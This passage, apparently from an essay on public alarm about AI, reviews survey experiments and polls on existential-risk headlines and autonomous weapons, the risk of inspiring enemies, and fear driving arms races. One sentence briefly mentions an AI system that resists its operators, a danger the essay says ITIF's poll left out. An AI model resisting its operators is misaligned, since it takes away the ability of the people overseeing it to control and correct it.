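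*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) looked for such evidence in three experiments with 10,800 people. Two experiments used 3,000 and 4,800 Americans, and the other used 1,500 people from the United States and 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about immediate harms such as bias, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants in the first experiment then answered questions about what AI was capable of causing, those in the second about how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter, and those in the third about all three.

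Headlines about AI catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they slightly increased it. In the second, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correcting for multiple hypotheses. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this drop. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they read.

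So reading about one danger doesn't seem to make people worry less about another. But the experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a few headlines. Legislatures have limited time and newspapers have limited front-page space, so dangers could still compete for attention there even if they don't in individual people's minds. Hoes and Gilardi also compared distant dangers with present ones, whereas the objection here is about weapons and software.

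Other evidence on that comparison is thin and mixed. In ITIF's poll, 54% of Americans said they were "very concerned" about weapons that fire without human involvement, compared with 56% for misinformation and 53% for government surveillance, so weapons hadn't pushed other worries aside. But the poll's list of six dangers didn't include an AI system that resists its operators. ITIF apparently didn't think of that danger, or didn't expect the public to. Governments dealt with both issues in the autumn of 2026, when the United States and China agreed on a channel for incidents with AI agents while diplomats argued about weapons in Geneva.

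### Pressure that only democracies feel

If public alarm works through voters, it will work best where governments have to win elections. An American campaign might secure a ban that the Chinese army ignores, which would create the one-sided restraint that worries the Pentagon.

The Chinese and Russian publics don't seem keener on autonomous weapons than Americans. In Ipsos's December 2018 poll, 60% of respondents in China and 59% in Russia opposed them, compared with 54% in Britain and 52% in the United States, according to Stop Killer Robots. These numbers need a lot of caution because Ipsos, in its later work, describes its Chinese sample as more urban, educated or affluent than the population (Ipsos, 2024), and people in either country may be careful about what they tell a pollster. The Russian figure also predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

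There is newer evidence for China but hardly any for Russia. Jungherr and colleagues surveyed 1,000 people in China and found relatively high support for military AI, with a smaller gap in support between lethal and non-lethal uses than in Europe. Fully autonomous killing was still the least popular use. Neither their survey nor Ipsos's 2024 survey of 27 countries included Russia. Even perfect data would be a poor guide to policy, because Russians who criticise the army can go to prison and China has no independent movement that could turn a poll result into pressure on the generals.

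The objection is therefore right about the imbalance, but it depends on public pressure constraining the American government, which hasn't happened so far. The Pentagon planned an autonomous warfare command and rewrote its targeting doctrine in the same year that about three-quarters of Americans asked for human approval. Alarm has so far had less effect than is claimed by either supporters, who say it moves governments, or critics, who say it constrains the United States.

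The limits Americans support would also weaken the military less than the critics suggest. In the ITIF poll, 71% wanted the country to research AI-controlled weapons even if it chose not to deploy them, which would preserve most of the capabilities that take years to rebuild. However, pollsters don't ask about the few tasks in which waiting for approval is dangerous. Taken literally, the rule that 73% supported would make a warship with AI-controlled guns wait for permission before firing at a piloted aircraft diving towards it. Many of the 73% might want an exception for such cases.

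### Giving enemies ideas

A film that shows how to murder a lecture hall full of students might interest someone who wants to do it. Public warnings about biological weapons had this effect on al-Qaeda. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led the group, wrote in 1999 that his side had become aware of these weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. Al-Qaeda then tried to develop some, without success.

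*Slaughterbots* probably did little harm of this kind. The Islamic State was already dropping grenades from commercial drones in Iraq before the film came out, and anyone can now watch videos of thousands of real drone attacks in Ukraine. Scharre's point that terrorists already had access to the technology weakens the film's argument for a ban, but it also means the film revealed little. The objection would be stronger for a danger that few people know about yet, such as a particular way to make a cyber agent spread, though campaigners can describe the harm in such cases without explaining the method.

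### Fear as a reason to build

The most serious harm from public alarm may be that frightened people want AI weapons for their own side. According to Swoboda and colleagues, a 2023 editorial in *Nature* claimed that doomsday talk about AI fuels a race among nations and so raises the risk of war with AI-powered weapons.

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use, but found the reverse. Each extra point of perceived risk was associated with 0.10 points more support for military AI, and the pattern held for fully autonomous killing. They suggest that some people may think AI is dangerous, assume that rivals are building it, and conclude that their own army needs it. Or people who rate the risks highly may simply think AI is powerful, for good and ill. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, and perceived risk had a much smaller effect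 than believing AI is beneficial.

Horowitz's experiments make the first explanation more credible, because he varied the scenario himself, and support for the weapons rose when foreigners were developing them. In the ITIF poll, 53% of Americans were very concerned about other nations using AI against the United States, nearly the same share as were very concerned about autonomous weapons in general. Among Republicans, 48% preferred developing the weapons to stay ahead of adversaries, while 34% preferred banning them.

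The effect of public alarm depends on what people are warned about. A warning that China is about to field killer swarms gives people a reason to build some, and if the warning is wrong, it can start an arms race that neither side wanted. People have no such reason when the warning is that the weapons misidentify people or that nobody is accountable for their mistakes. Most opponents of the weapons already raise objections of this kind. In the 2020 Ipsos poll, 66% of opponents said machines should not be allowed to kill, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% feared technical failures (Human Rights Watch). Campaigners who want a rule on human approval would do better to build on those objections than to describe foreign arsenals.
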